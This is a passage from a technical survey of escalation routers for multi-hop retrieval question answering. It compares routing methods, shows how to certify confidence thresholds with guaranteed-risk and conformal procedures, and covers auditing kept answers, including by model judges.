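(F1 can't be negative, but the regression can still predict a negative value.) IRCoT had the highest predicted F1, but its lead of 0.03 over PRUNE was too small to justify about 500 more tokens. RASER-3 would have chosen IRCoT with λ below about 0.00006, and would have kept the answer "I don't know" with λ above about 0.00014.

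The two versions chose differently on the question of when the conqueror of the Achaemenid Empire died. RASER-2's estimate of 0.164 fell below its threshold, so it kept "I don't know". RASER-3 predicted an F1 of 0.50 for IRCoT and 0.07 for PRUNE, ran IRCoT and found the answer. Lowering RASER-2's threshold, which Li and colleagues blame for the miss, would not have helped, because its only escalation route was PRUNE, which failed on this question. RASER-2 would have used about 3,000 more tokens and still been wrong.

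### What RASER saves and what it gives up

The table below averages results across all six models and three benchmarks, weighted by number of questions. The rows for fixed policies and random choice follow from the published results for each model and benchmark.

| Policy | F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0.503 | about 1,180 |
| PRUNE on a random 14% | 0.509 | about 1,500 |
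| RASER-2 | 0.520 | 1,514 |
| IRCoT on a random 36% | 0.535 | about 2,160 |
| Always PRUNE | 0.546 | about 3,460 |
| RASER-3 | 0.562 | 2,157 |
| Always IRCoT | 0.593 | about 3,900 |

RASER-2 used 44% of the tokens of always running PRUNE and scored 0.026 F1 lower. PRUNE's whole gain over the first pass was only 0.043 F1, so RASER-2 kept about 40% of the gain for about 15% of the extra tokens. It gained more per extra token than always running PRUNE, but lost most of the total gain. On MuSiQue with Mistral Small, RASER-2 scored 0.306, compared with 0.397 for always running PRUNE.

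RASER-2 escalated 14% of questions, and PRUNE helps on about the same share, so Li and colleagues conclude that the router neither over-escalates nor under-escalates. But similar rates don't show that the router picked the right questions. They also report that PRUNE helped about three times as often on questions with a high estimate as on those with a low one. If "high" means above the threshold, RASER-2 escalated only about a third of the questions that PRUNE would have clearly improved.

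A lower threshold looks worthwhile. At 0.10, RASER-2 escalated 24% of questions and scored 0.530. The extra escalations gained about 0.10 F1 each, nearly as much as the 0.12 from those it was already making.

RASER-3 is the stronger result. It beat always running PRUNE while using far fewer tokens, and it beat random use of IRCoT by 0.027. That second lead would shrink to about 0.017 if RASER-3's token count leaves out the first answer on questions that went to IRCoT, as it may. Using RASER-2's budget to run IRCoT on a random 12% of questions would have scored 0.514, close to RASER-2's 0.520. A better escalation method can therefore help almost as much as a better choice of questions.

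RASER-3 failed badly in one case, 2WikiMultiHopQA with Mistral Small. It scored 0.451 with 979 tokens per question, almost the same as never escalating, while running IRCoT on every question scored 0.658. An average over many models can hide such a failure, so an operator should check the escalation rate and the score for the model in use.

The type of classifier matters little here. Plain logistic regression with the same six features scored 0.531, slightly above the decision trees, and used nearly the same number of tokens. It is also easier to inspect, so it is a sensible first choice.

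### Would RASER catch a confident error?

In all of Li and colleagues' worked examples of useful escalation, the initial answer is "I don't know". A system can escalate every such answer with one line of code, so these examples don't show that RASER can catch confident errors.

The features give some reason for optimism. If the model had answered the Luther question with "Katharina von Bora", the search scores, the bridge cues and the question type would have been the same, because they don't depend on the answer, and the answer would still have been three words long. Only the confidence feature could have changed, perhaps to 0.6, which was its value for the correct answer "Hillary Clinton" in another example. Since the classifier relies mostly on the search scores, it might have escalated the question anyway, which a plain threshold on the answer's confidence can't do.

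However, feature importance is averaged over many questions, so it doesn't show how one feature affects one decision. The search scores also measure only how similar the passages are to the question. RASER can learn that questions with such scores often gain from PRUNE, but not that the author's name is missing. It would treat a confident right answer with the same features the same way.

The scores don't have a simple meaning either. These are three of the published examples:

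| Question | First answer | Confidence | Score gap | Top score | Estimated chance that PRUNE helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the state with a certain building voted in 2016 | right | 0.6 | 0.149 | 0.778 | 0.010 |
| Which province borders Lago District's province | "I don't know" | 0.0 | 0.268 | 0.837 | 0.830 |
| When the Achaemenid Empire's conqueror died | "I don't know" | 0.8 | 0.059 | 0.681 | 0.164 |

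The question with the largest gap and the highest top score was also the most likely to be escalated. Li and colleagues interpret a large gap as a clear winner among the passages, which might suggest that the answer is safe, but here the search had found Lago District's own page, which is a good starting point for a second hop. A different model answered this question, so the estimates aren't strictly comparable. The last row shows a flaw in the confidence feature, which gave a refusal a score of 0.8.

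Li and colleagues don't report how often RASER escalates wrong answers that aren't refusals, but anyone with a labelled sample can find out by removing the refusals and measuring what share of the remaining recoverable questions the router escalates. The full router should also beat a rule that escalates only refusals. If most of its gain comes from escalating "I don't know" answers, it is doing what low-confidence routing already does.

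### Letting confidence change direction

Lathkar trained a router to choose between the first pass and the graph system. The router was meant to exploit the inversion reported for three-hop questions, where higher confidence went with a greater need to escalate. The evidence for that inversion is weak, but the design would be useful wherever the relationship between confidence and the need to escalate varies by question type.

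The idea is to multiply the confidence *c* by the estimated number of hops *h* and use the product as a feature. In a logistic model, the probability *p* that escalation helps is then given by

$$
\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 c + b_2 h + b_3\, c h .
$$

The effect of confidence is $b_1 + b_3 h$, where $h$ is the number of hops. With invented values of $b_1 = -4$ and $b_3 = 2$, the effect is −2 for single-hop questions, 0 for two hops and +2 for three. The router would escalate single-hop questions when confidence is low and three-hop questions when it is high, which one fixed confidence threshold can't do.

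Decision trees can do this without the product by splitting first on the number of hops and then on confidence. Either way, the system has to estimate the number of hops from the question's wording, and a wrong estimate could make it use confidence in the wrong direction.

In one version of Lathkar's router, the product had an importance of 22.7%. The version behind the main equal-cost result doesn't list the product among its features, so that result can't be credited to it. The number of hops had an importance of 1.9% in that version. Tests with the same features give some indirect evidence for the general idea. Decision trees predicted which questions needed escalation with an AUC of 0.693, compared with 0.541 for logistic regression, which can't reverse a feature's effect without a product term. But the trees may also have found a curved relationship between confidence and gain that has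 nothing to do with hops.

On three-hop MuSiQue questions, where inversion should help most, the learned router had an AUC of 0.669, while reversing the raw confidence score gave 0.702. The difference is within sampling error, but the router shows no advantage on the questions that motivated it.

### Why the hand-written rules did worse

Lathkar also tested hand-written rules based on the inversion. They escalated bridge questions when confidence was high, never escalated comparison questions, and escalated other questions when confidence was low. These rules averaged 0.368 F1, compared with 0.385 for the ordinary low-confidence rule.

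Lathkar blames the rule that never escalated comparison questions, many of which would have gained from the graph, and the pattern matching that mistook some bridge questions for comparisons. The first explanation is convincing because the graph system scored 0.542 on HotpotQA's comparison questions, while the first pass scored 0.277. A rule that never escalated them was bound to lose accuracy.

The rule for bridge questions was also flawed because it reversed confidence for all of them, based on a finding about three-hop MuSiQue questions. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA bridge questions, confidence pointed slightly in the usual direction. Even on MuSiQue as a whole, the rules scored 0.302 against 0.305.

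### What the learned router gained

Lathkar compared the learned router with one that used only features of the question, such as its length and number of named entities. Both escalated about 32% of questions to the graph system.

| F1 | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question features only | 0.524 | 0.182 | 0.074 | 0.399 | 0.295 |
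| Learned router | 0.553 | 0.272 | 0.112 | 0.358 | 0.324 |

Part of the 0.029 lead could come from differences in training. A question-only router trained the same way as the learned router scored 0.300, which reduces the learned router's lead to 0.024 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.036). Random escalation at the same rate would have scored about 0.284.

The learned router fell behind the question-only router on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It more likely escalated too few questions overall than too many comparison questions, which is Lathkar's explanation. Only 45 of the 300 questions there were comparisons, and the graph system beat the first pass by 0.326 on the dataset as a whole. The two routers had the same total budget for the four datasets, and the question-only router may have used more of it on this one.

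The two routers also weren't compared at equal cost. A router that sees only the question can send it straight to the graph system, while the learned router needs a first answer every time. Lathkar estimates that a graph answer costs 5 times as much as a first-pass answer. If a first-pass answer costs 1, the learned router costs 1 + 0.32 × 5 = 2.6 per question. At that cost, the question-only router could escalate 40% of questions instead of 32%. If the extra ones gained as much as the average remaining question, its score would rise from 0.300 to about 0.320, eliminating nearly all of the learned router's lead. The learned router also used a feature that required extra sampled answers, whose cost the comparison left out.

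Lathkar advertises an AUC of 0.759 from only 200 labelled questions. These figures come from different experiments. The 0.759 is for HotpotQA bridge questions alone, with a router trained on most of the 1,800 labelled questions. The F1 scores come from training on that many labels too. In the test that varied the number of labels, the AUC over all questions was:

| Labelled questions | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,800 |
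|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.506 | 0.607 | 0.619 | 0.660 | 0.673 |

Lathkar notes that 200 labels give 90% of the AUC reached with the full set. But a random score gets 0.5, so 200 labels give only about 62% of the full set's improvement over chance, and 100 labels were useless. A team with 200 labelled questions can start testing a router, but it should expect a weak one.

### How much seeing the answer helps

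Lathkar offers a theorem to explain why a router should look at the first answer before deciding. It uses mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *Q* be the question, *A* the first answer and $G^*$ whether escalation would help. Then

$$
I(Q, A;\, G^*) = I(Q;\, G^*) + I(A;\, G^* \mid Q) \;\ge\; I(Q;\, G^*) .
$$

The last term before the inequality is the information the answer adds once the question is known, and it can't be negative. So the best possible signal that uses both the question and the answer is at least as informative as the best one that uses only the question.

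The main text of *Anchored Confabulation* states this for *any* signal computed from the answer, which is false. A signal that takes the answer as input but always returns a confidence of 0.5 carries no information. The longer proof in the appendix supports the claim for the best signals. The distinction matters in Lathkar's own results, where the wording-based confidence score predicted the need to escalate less well than a classifier that used only question features.

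So a router that looks at the answer should also keep the question features. By the same reasoning, information from the search can help, and RASER's two most important features come from the search. But the theorem doesn't account for the computation needed to get the information, so it can't show whether the extra information justifies generating a first answer. It also assumes that the router uses the information perfectly, which a classifier trained on a few hundred labels won't do.

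### When to route at all

A router has to beat three policies that need no training: never escalating, always escalating, and escalating at random for the same money. Lathkar's learned router beats random escalation when both escalate the same share of questions. The result changes if the random policy chooses before the first pass and spends the savings on more graph answers:

| Share the router escalates | Cost per question | Learned router | Random, same share | Random, same cost |
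|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2.6 | 0.324 | 0.284 | 0.306 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 0.405 | 0.361 | 0.403 |
| 72% | 4.6 | 0.426 | 0.395 | 0.444 |

The last column assumes Lathkar's cost ratio of five. At 72%, the router did worse than sending a random 90% of questions straight to the graph system. Using the graph system for every question would have cost 5.0 and scored 0.472, about 9% more money than the router for 0.046 more F1. The router is a poor choice at that setting for almost everyone, although Lathkar's headline result uses it.

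In general, let a first-pass answer cost $C_1$ and an escalated answer cost $C_2$. If the escalation starts from scratch, a router that escalates a share *r* of questions is cheaper than always escalating only when

$$
C_1 + r C_2 < C_2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r < 1 - \frac{C_1}{C_2} .
$$

With a ratio of five, the limit is 80%. The first pass's cost matters less when escalation is much more expensive. At a ratio of 20, random choice at the same cost as the 72% setting would score about 0.405, below the router's 0.426. The limit doesn't apply to PRUNE, which reuses the first pass's passages and answer.

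All routers give the same results when they escalate no questions or every question, so any router's lead over another must fall to zero at those two rates. Lathkar's learned router led the low-confidence rule by 0.006 when both escalated 5% of questions, by 0.055 at 55% and by 0.023 at 90%. A comparison at one escalation rate can therefore make a router's lead look much larger or smaller than it would be at the rate an operator's budget allows.

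Routing is most attractive when escalation helps some questions and harms others, because a good router can then beat both always escalating and never escalating. GPT-OSS-120B on HotpotQA may be an example. It scored 0.777 on the first pass, 0.769 when always running PRUNE, 0.763 when always running IRCoT, and 0.787 with RASER-3. With 500 questions, RASER-3's lead of 0.010 over the first pass could easily be luck. If escalation helps almost everywhere and the operator can pay for it, as with Lathkar's graph system, it is better to skip the first pass and escalate everything.

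## Setting the threshold and auditing the answers that are kept

A router needs a threshold whether it ranks questions by confidence or by predicted gain. The threshold can miss its target error rate on new questions more often than not if it is chosen in the obvious way, which is to label some questions, decide on a tolerable error rate, and take the lowest threshold that meets it on those questions.

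Bacellar tested this rule with the retrieval confidence score, which estimates whether a search found every needed passage. The test pooled 1,000 MuSiQue questions and split them in half at random 2,000 times. Each time, one half served to fit the score and choose the threshold, and the other half to check it. The threshold missed its target in 56% to 67% of the splits, depending on the target, and missed by more than two percentage points in 30% to 46%. (An error here means that a kept question lacks a needed passage, not that its answer is wrong.)

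The rule picks a threshold whose measured error rate is only just within the target, which leaves no margin if the error rate is higher on new questions. It also tries many thresholds and takes the lowest that passes, which favours thresholds that passed by chance.

### Four different error rates

A stricter threshold isn't always safer, as the four-answer example near the start showed. Raising τ lowers the error rate among kept answers only if the answers it removes are wrong more often than the kept answers as a whole. When Bacellar raised the threshold in 100 small steps, the error rate went up at 19 of them on MuSiQue and at 51 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

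The *number* of wrong answers kept can't rise with τ, so it matters what that number is divided by. In an example from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, a model keeps 10 of 100 questions and gets two of them wrong. That is an error rate of 20% among kept answers and 2% among all questions. Case A of the thousand-question example gives four different rates:

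| Rate | Case A | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, among kept answers | 288 of 568 (51%) | how far a user can trust a kept answer |
| Wrong and kept, among all questions | 288 of 1,000 (29%) | how often a question gets a wrong first-pass answer |
| Kept, among wrong answers | 288 of 600 (48%) | how many errors the router misses |
| Escalated, among right answers | 120 of 400 (30%) | how many escalations it wastes |

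An operator should choose one of these before setting a target, because a guarantee for one doesn't carry over to the others.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a procedure that controls the error rate among kept answers. The operator chooses a target rate and a small probability δ of missing it. With *m* labelled questions, the procedure works like this:

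1. Sort the questions by confidence.
2. Try the threshold that keeps the more confident half. Count the answers kept, *n*, and the wrong ones among them, *k*.
3. Compute an upper bound *b* on the true error rate by solving

$$
\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil} .
$$

4. If *b* is below the target, try a lower threshold. If not, try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time, for $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ looks in all.
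5. Use the lowest threshold that passed.

The left side of the equation is the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors if the true rate were *b*. The right side sets that chance very small, so a true rate above *b* is unlikely. Each look gives a bad threshold another chance to pass by luck, and dividing δ by the number of looks corrects for this. Step 5 is Bacellar's version. The original returns the last threshold tried along with its bound, and that bound can be slightly above the target.

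Here are the first three looks for an invented set of 500 questions, with a target of 25% and δ = 0.10. The search takes nine looks, so each gets a ninth of δ, or about 0.011.

| Look | Kept | Wrong | Observed rate | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 40 | 16.0% | 22% | passes, so lower τ |
| 2 | 375 | 80 | 21.3% | 27% | fails, so raise τ |
| 3 | 312 | 56 | 17.9% | 23% | passes, so lower τ |

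The simple rule would have accepted the threshold at the second look, because 21.3% is below 25%. Guaranteed-risk selection rejects it because 375 answers are too few to rule out a true rate above 25%.

Bacellar ran both rules on the same 2,000 splits, with δ = 0.10:

| Target | Simple rule: missed | Simple rule: kept | Guaranteed: missed | Guaranteed: kept | Guaranteed: no threshold found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
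| 30% | 56% | 80% | 6% | 64% | 0% |
| 25% | 61% | 68% | 7% | 42% | 6% |
| 20% | 64% | 51% | 7% | 9% | 60% |
| 15% | 67% | 35% | 4% | 1% | 93% |

The guaranteed rule stayed within its 10% allowance at every target, even though Bacellar fitted the score on the same questions used to choose the threshold, which strictly breaks the method's assumptions. However, the guarantee reduces coverage. At a target of 20%, the rule found no threshold in most splits and escalated every question in them. It kept 9% of questions on average when those splits are counted as zero, and about 22% in the splits where it found a threshold.

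With more labels and a better signal, far fewer answers have to be discarded. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images and a classifier that was already right 93.5% of the time. They guaranteed an error rate of 1% with 99.9% confidence and still kept 79% of the test images.

Another way to avoid the correction for repeated looks is to choose the threshold on one set of questions and certify it on another, as *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does. Only one threshold is tested on the second set, so the bound can use all of δ. With 500 questions, the gain is small. If 250 are used for certification and the threshold keeps half of them, up to 24 wrong answers out of 125 (19%) would pass a 25% target. Using all 500 with the correction, the limit at the same coverage is 46 out of 250 (18%). Splitting is still cleaner because the first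 set can also be used to fit the score.

Bacellar also tried a fixed list of thresholds from strict to loose. It kept more questions (49% to 71% at targets of 25% and 30%) but exceeded the target on the test half in 13% to 21% of splits. Noise in the test half will explain some of those misses, but the binary search looks like the safer default.

### What RouteNLP's conformal threshold controls

Conformal methods set a threshold from labelled calibration examples, and their guarantees assume only that new questions come from the same source as the calibration set. *RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies the idea to a router with four models and six business tasks, such as classifying customer requests. The uncertainty score is one minus the probability of each token, averaged over the answer. An answer goes to the next model if its score is above a threshold.

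Each threshold was set on 500 calibration examples. The claim is that the system will keep an inadequate answer on at most 5% of questions. The observed rate was 4.2%, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 6.6%.

The guarantee doesn't follow from the stated rule, which sorts only the *correctly handled* examples by uncertainty and puts the threshold at their 95th percentile. If 400 of 500 answers are right, the threshold is the 381st lowest uncertainty among those 400, since 0.95 × 401 rounds up to 381. This limits wasted escalations, because a new right answer has at most about a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

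The calculation doesn't use the 100 wrong answers. If they are all confident errors, the system keeps every one, and 20% of questions get a wrong answer that nobody reviews, which is four times the target. This case matters most when bridge facts are missing.

The method therefore does not guarantee the 4.2% rate measured on these tasks. The rate was 7.2% with 100 calibration examples and 5.8% with 250, although the intervals around both include 5%. It rose to 8.1% when some of the questions came from a different domain.

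Taking the percentile over wrong answers instead does limit how many of them the system keeps. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) calibrated a hallucination detector this way, using similarity between the answer and the passages, to catch 95% of hallucinations. It caught about 94.5% on two benchmarks of real model errors, as intended, but it also flagged 88% of the good answers on one and 100% on the other. The guarantee was valid, but similarity was too weak a signal for the detector to be useful. A router using this threshold would escalate nearly every answer.

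For wrong kept answers as a share of *all* questions, Sun and colleagues give a valid check that is easy to compute. Fix the threshold, run the system on *n* new labelled questions and count the wrong answers it keeps, *m*. The threshold passes if

$$
\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \text{target}.
$$

With 500 questions and a target of 5%, a threshold passes if it keeps at most 24 wrong answers. The 1 added to the numerator is a precaution, equivalent to counting the next question as an error. This check is more lenient than guaranteed-risk selection because it controls the average risk over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, and the threshold in use can have a higher risk than that average.

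A system can pass without being good. Sun and colleagues report their main results at a target of 45%, and the strictest targets that passed on their three benchmarks were 30% to 40%. On all three benchmarks, the middle model of their three was more accurate and cheaper on its own than the certified cascade.

*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) drops the confidence threshold because it has no formal link to an error rate. The system samples 16 answers to each question, uses calibration data to decide which candidates remain plausible, and keeps an answer only if exactly one candidate is left. This gives a valid upper bound on the share of all questions for which the system keeps a wrong answer. So far the method works only for multiple choice, and open questions would first need a way to group answers with the same meaning.

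### How a 5% average can hide three-hop errors

All of these guarantees are marginal, which means that they hold on average over the whole mix of questions. Dou and colleagues note that no method can guarantee a rate for each individual question without further assumptions. An operator can still check groups of questions, and needs to. Take these invented figures for a system that meets a 5% target among kept answers:

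| | Single-hop | Three-hop | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept at the current τ | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong | 18 (2%) | 32 (32%) | 50 (5.0%) |
| Kept at a higher τ | 700 | 60 | 760 |
| Wrong | 7 (1%) | 24 (40%) | 31 (4.1%) |

Nearly a third of the kept three-hop answers are wrong. Raising τ lowers the error rate among kept answers overall but raises it for three-hop questions, because wrong answers in that group tend to have higher confidence than correct ones. An operator watching only the last column would think the change had worked.

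Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real classifiers. On all five of their datasets, average accuracy rose as the system kept fewer answers. On one, a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell. On another, which tests whether one sentence implies another, keeping half of the answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group.

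The remedy is to set and certify a separate threshold for each hop count, but this takes many labels. With 100 labelled three-hop questions, a 5% error target and δ = 0.10, guaranteed-risk selection can certify a threshold only if it keeps at least 83 answers and all of them are correct. Most systems can't meet this requirement, so it may be more practical to escalate every question that looks like three hops until there are enough labels.

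### Auditing a random share of the kept answers

Ordinary logs contain no evidence about confident errors, so the operator has to pick kept answers at random and send them to a person or a stronger system to check. The choice has to be random because users mostly complain about errors they can recognise, and a wrong answer like "Katharina von Bora" looks plausible.

Suppose that a reviewer checks 200 kept answers and finds 30 wrong. The estimated error rate is $\hat p$ = 0.15. With *n* = 200 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

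$$
\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} = 10.7\% \text{ to } 20.6\% .
$$

If the system keeps 10,000 answers a week, somewhere between about 1,070 and 2,060 of them are wrong. That is enough to rule out an error rate of 10%, but not quite enough to confirm one below 20%. Narrower intervals need many more audits:

| True error rate | Audits for ±5 points | ±3 points | ±2 points |
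|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 75 | about 200 | about 460 |
| 15% | about 200 | about 540 | about 1,220 |
| 30% | about 320 | about 900 | about 2,020 |

Audits can also run continuously. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) uses them in a system that reuses stored answers for similar questions. If the system audits each answer with probability φ and finds *A* wrong ones, the estimated number of wrong answers that reached users is

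$$
\frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi}\,A .
$$

If a random 2% of the kept answers are audited (φ = 2%) and six are wrong, an estimated 294 more wrong answers went uncaught, with a standard error of about 120. This estimate stays valid when the question mix changes, because its validity depends only on choosing the audited answers at random.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use such audits to adjust the threshold automatically. Their system reviews every answer below τ and spot-checks the rest. Whenever a review finds an error, τ changes by

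$$
\eta\,\frac{1-\pi-\alpha}{\pi},
$$

where π is the chance that this answer had of being reviewed, α is the share of all errors that may go unreviewed, and η sets the size of the steps. Let α be 10% and the spot-check rate 2%. An error found below the threshold had π = 1, so it lowers τ by 0.1η. An error found in a spot check had π = 0.02, so it raises τ by 44η. The step is so large because the one error stands for about 50 confident errors.

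The method needs no assumptions about the traffic, but it is slow. With η = 0.01, the gap between the expected share of unreviewed errors and α is guaranteed to be below five percentage points only after 3,000 errors. If the confidence signal is inverted, τ will keep rising until the system escalates nearly everything.

### When the auditor is a model

Gibbs and colleagues assume that the reviewer is always right, but every model makes mistakes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* gives error rates for models checking answers against retrieved passages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the answers with hallucinations and wrongly flagged 28.8% of those without. Perplexity's Decider missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%.

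If 15% of kept answers are really wrong, GPT-6 Sol would flag 0.15 × 0.941 + 0.85 × 0.288, or 39%, while the Decider would flag 13%. An operator can correct for this by having people label a sample of both good and bad answers to measure the two error rates. The corrected estimate is

$$
\frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false alarm rate}}{1 - \text{miss rate} - \text{false alarm rate}},
$$

which brings GPT-6 Sol's 39% back to 15%. Filtering by the auditor's own confidence is less promising, because GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 69% of its mistakes.

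If the auditor is the system that questions normally escalate to, a person should settle the disagreements and check some of the agreements, since models often make the same confident errors. The auditor should also run a new search instead of relying on the passages retrieved in the first pass.

### Splitting the audit by hop count

If three-hop questions account for 10% of kept answers, a random audit of 200 will contain about 20 of them. Six errors in 20 give a confidence interval of roughly 15% to 52% for the error rate, which is too wide to act on. Sampling a fixed number of answers at each hop count works better. The router's estimate of the hop count can be used to group the answers, and the reviewer can record the true count.

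Suppose that the operator audits 100 single-hop and 100 three-hop answers and finds two and 28 errors. The three-hop interval is now 20% to 38%. There are 30 errors in 200 audits again, but the overall error rate isn't 15%, because the audit contains far more three-hop answers than the traffic does. Weighting each group by its share of kept answers gives

$$
0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 28\% = 4.6\% .
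$$

Reviewers should also record why an answer was wrong. A missing bridge, a mix-up of names and a misread passage need different escalation targets, and this review is the easiest way to find out how common each one is.

### When to repeat the audit

A certified threshold applies only to the system it was certified on. A new model changes the confidence scores, and a new index changes which bridge facts a search can find, so either change requires a new audit and usually a new threshold.

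The question mix can change without any action by the operator, and such a change is easier to overlook. In the two-group example, if three-hop questions grow from 10% to 20% of kept answers, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 8% even though neither group's error rate changes. Monitoring the escalation rate may not reveal the problem, because that rate can fall along with accuracy, as it did in the image tests by Mitra and colleagues.

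Guo and colleagues reset their thresholds every week during an eight-week trial with about 5,000 customer-service requests a day. Their rate of inadequate kept answers was 4.8%. Two experts also reviewed 500 random responses and found 2.6% unacceptable, compared with 1.8% for the previous system. The confidence interval around 2.6% is about 1.5% to 4.4%, so the difference could be chance. Comparing two audits of 200 answers each is even less sensitive, and with an error rate near 15% it can reliably detect only changes of about ten percentage points or more.

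### When no threshold qualifies

If guaranteed-risk selection finds no threshold, there may be too few labels or the signal may be too weak. Even if every kept answer is correct, certifying a 5% error target with 500 labelled questions and δ = 0.10 requires at least 88 kept answers, and a 1% target requires at least 448.

The observed error rate at strict thresholds shows which problem it is. If that rate is comfortably below the target, more labels should help. Bacellar's score had an error rate of 20.6% when it kept half of the questions, so a much larger labelled set could probably certify a 20% target at somewhat less than half coverage. If the observed rate never falls below the target, more labels won't help, and the system needs a different signal or a better first search.

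Until then, the system should escalate every question in the affected group. With no answers kept, the group meets any target for kept answers, but the escalated answers may still be wrong. Under Sun and colleagues' guarantee, a wrong answer from the fallback likewise doesn't count as an error. The operator should audit escalated answers too, and let the system decline to answer if they also miss the target.

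If the target has to change, the new one needs a fresh set of labelled questions. An operator who loosens the target until some threshold passes on the same questions is again picking whatever happened to look good on that set.
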